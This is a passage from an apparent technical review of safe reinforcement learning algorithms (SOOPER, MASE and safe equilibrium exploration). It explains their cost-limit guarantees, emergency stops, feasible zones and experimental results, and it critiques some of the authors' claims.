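The original safety argument holds when transitions are deterministic and the start state is fixed. This may be why SOOPER stayed within its limits in all the experiments, since simulated robots often have little randomness. On a real race car, with a prior policy from a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward over five runs without exceeding the cost limit.

### Limits that hold in every run

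SBSRL, ActSafe and SOOPER all limit the expected cost of an episode. Their theorems guarantee, with probability 1 − δ or 1 − 2δ, that this expected cost stays within the limit throughout learning, though individual episodes may still exceed it.

MASE, the algorithm with an emergency stop from Wachi and colleagues, covers every step. Their general formulation requires

g(s_t, a_t) ≤ b_t at every step t

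where g is now a cost, so low values are safe, and the agent learns the threshold b_t only when it reaches step t. For a limit on the total cost of every single run, the threshold is the remaining budget:

b_{t+1} = ( b_t − g(s_t, a_t) ) / γ

With a budget of 1 and γ = 0.9, an action with a cost of 0.7 leaves a budget of 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, for the next step. Wachi and colleagues also claim to cover limits on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. The claim conflicts with their remark that their formulation excludes expected-cost limits, and it can hold in general only if the limit is zero or the transitions are deterministic.

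MASE's benchmark is also the true constrained optimum, but this requires the optimal policy to stay below the threshold by some margin m at every step. Once the agent knows all costs to within m/2, its upper estimates are at most m too high, so the agent never blocks an action of the optimal policy. If the penalty for an emergency stop is also larger than anything the agent could earn, the best policy with penalties is the constrained optimum.

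For a version based on generalized linear models, the regret after this point is at most of the order of

T · √( p³ (N − t*) )

where p is the number of features and t* is the episode from which the estimates are accurate enough. The bound leaves out the loss before t*, and t* may never come. It exists only if the agent's experience varies enough in all features. If one feature is zero in everything the agent can safely do, the agent never learns what it implies. (The formula for t* also lacks a square. Halving m should roughly quadruple t*, because the intervals shrink with the square root of the amount of data, but the formula only doubles it.)

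Wachi and colleagues tested a version of MASE with a GP and deep learning on two simulated robots, with a limit of 20 on the total cost of each episode. MASE kept to the limit in every episode. Three standard methods broke it repeatedly, and Sauté RL, which is designed to keep every episode within a limit, broke it in some. MASE ended with a lower reward than the other methods. The researchers suspect that its frequent emergency stops kept the agent from exploring.

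### The equilibrium between the feasible zone and the model

A car without an emergency stop needs a guarantee that it can stay safe forever. Yang and colleagues address this case for unknown but deterministic dynamics. Their model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. A feasible zone, as defined earlier, keeps the agent safe whichever of these states occurs.

Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between two steps. The first finds the largest feasible zone under the current model by solving a Bellman equation for safety:

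G(x, a) = γ · max over possible next states x′ of { min over actions a′ of G(x′, a′) }

for permitted states x, and G(x, a) = 1 for forbidden ones. The solution is γ^n if the worst case leads to a violation after n steps, and zero if the agent can avoid one forever. The zone consists of all pairs where G is zero. In the second step, the agent observes every transition inside the zone. It then removes from the model all transitions elsewhere that would contradict these observations, given a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics.

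Suppose a rover in a corridor can stay put or drive right, but does not know how far each drive will take it. Cell 3 is unsafe. The rover knows that driving right from cell 0 takes it to cell 1, and that driving right never takes it backwards. If L = 1.9, a drive from cell 1 must end within 1.9 cells of cell 1, so it ends in cell 1 or 2, and the rover may try it. If L = 2, the drive could also end in cell 3, so the rover has to stay where it is.

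The process ends when the zone is the largest possible under the model and data from the zone can no longer improve the model. Yang and colleagues call this the equilibrium of safe exploration and present it as the first answer to how far safe exploration can go. The set R̄_ε(S₀) had already provided an answer for known transitions and an unknown safety function, and it also stays the same after another round of expansion.

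However, there can be several equilibria, and the definition does not single one out. The largest feasible zone under the true dynamics is always an equilibrium, because an agent that knew all transitions inside it could certify the whole zone, and no correct model permits a larger one. But the agent may have no safe way to learn those transitions. Without approximations, SEE finds the smallest equilibrium, because it starts with what the initial model can certify and adds only what the data justify. The definition of R̄_ε(S₀) avoids the ambiguity by starting from the seed.

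The experiments compared the final zone with the largest one under the true dynamics:

| Task | Share of the largest zone | Share with a higher L |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a simple moving mass) | 100% with L = 1.73 | 1.1% with L = 2 |
| Pendulum | 52% with L = 3 | 8.6% with L = 4 |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 96% with L = 3 | – |

SEE had no violations in any of the tasks. For the double integrator, the true constant is 1.73, and L = 1.9 still gave 100%. The sudden drop at L = 2 probably has the same cause as in the corridor: the states lie on a grid of whole numbers, and at L = 2 the model no longer excludes landing points two cells apart. Initial knowledge matters just as much, since the agent reached 0.04% of the zone when it knew the exact dynamics only at a single point.

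On the pendulum, the missing 48% may be impossible to explore safely from the initial model. It may also be due to the approximation that Yang and colleagues use in the second step, because they know of no fast exact method. The approximation can leave impossible transitions in the model, and each of these can keep the agent out of a safe state.
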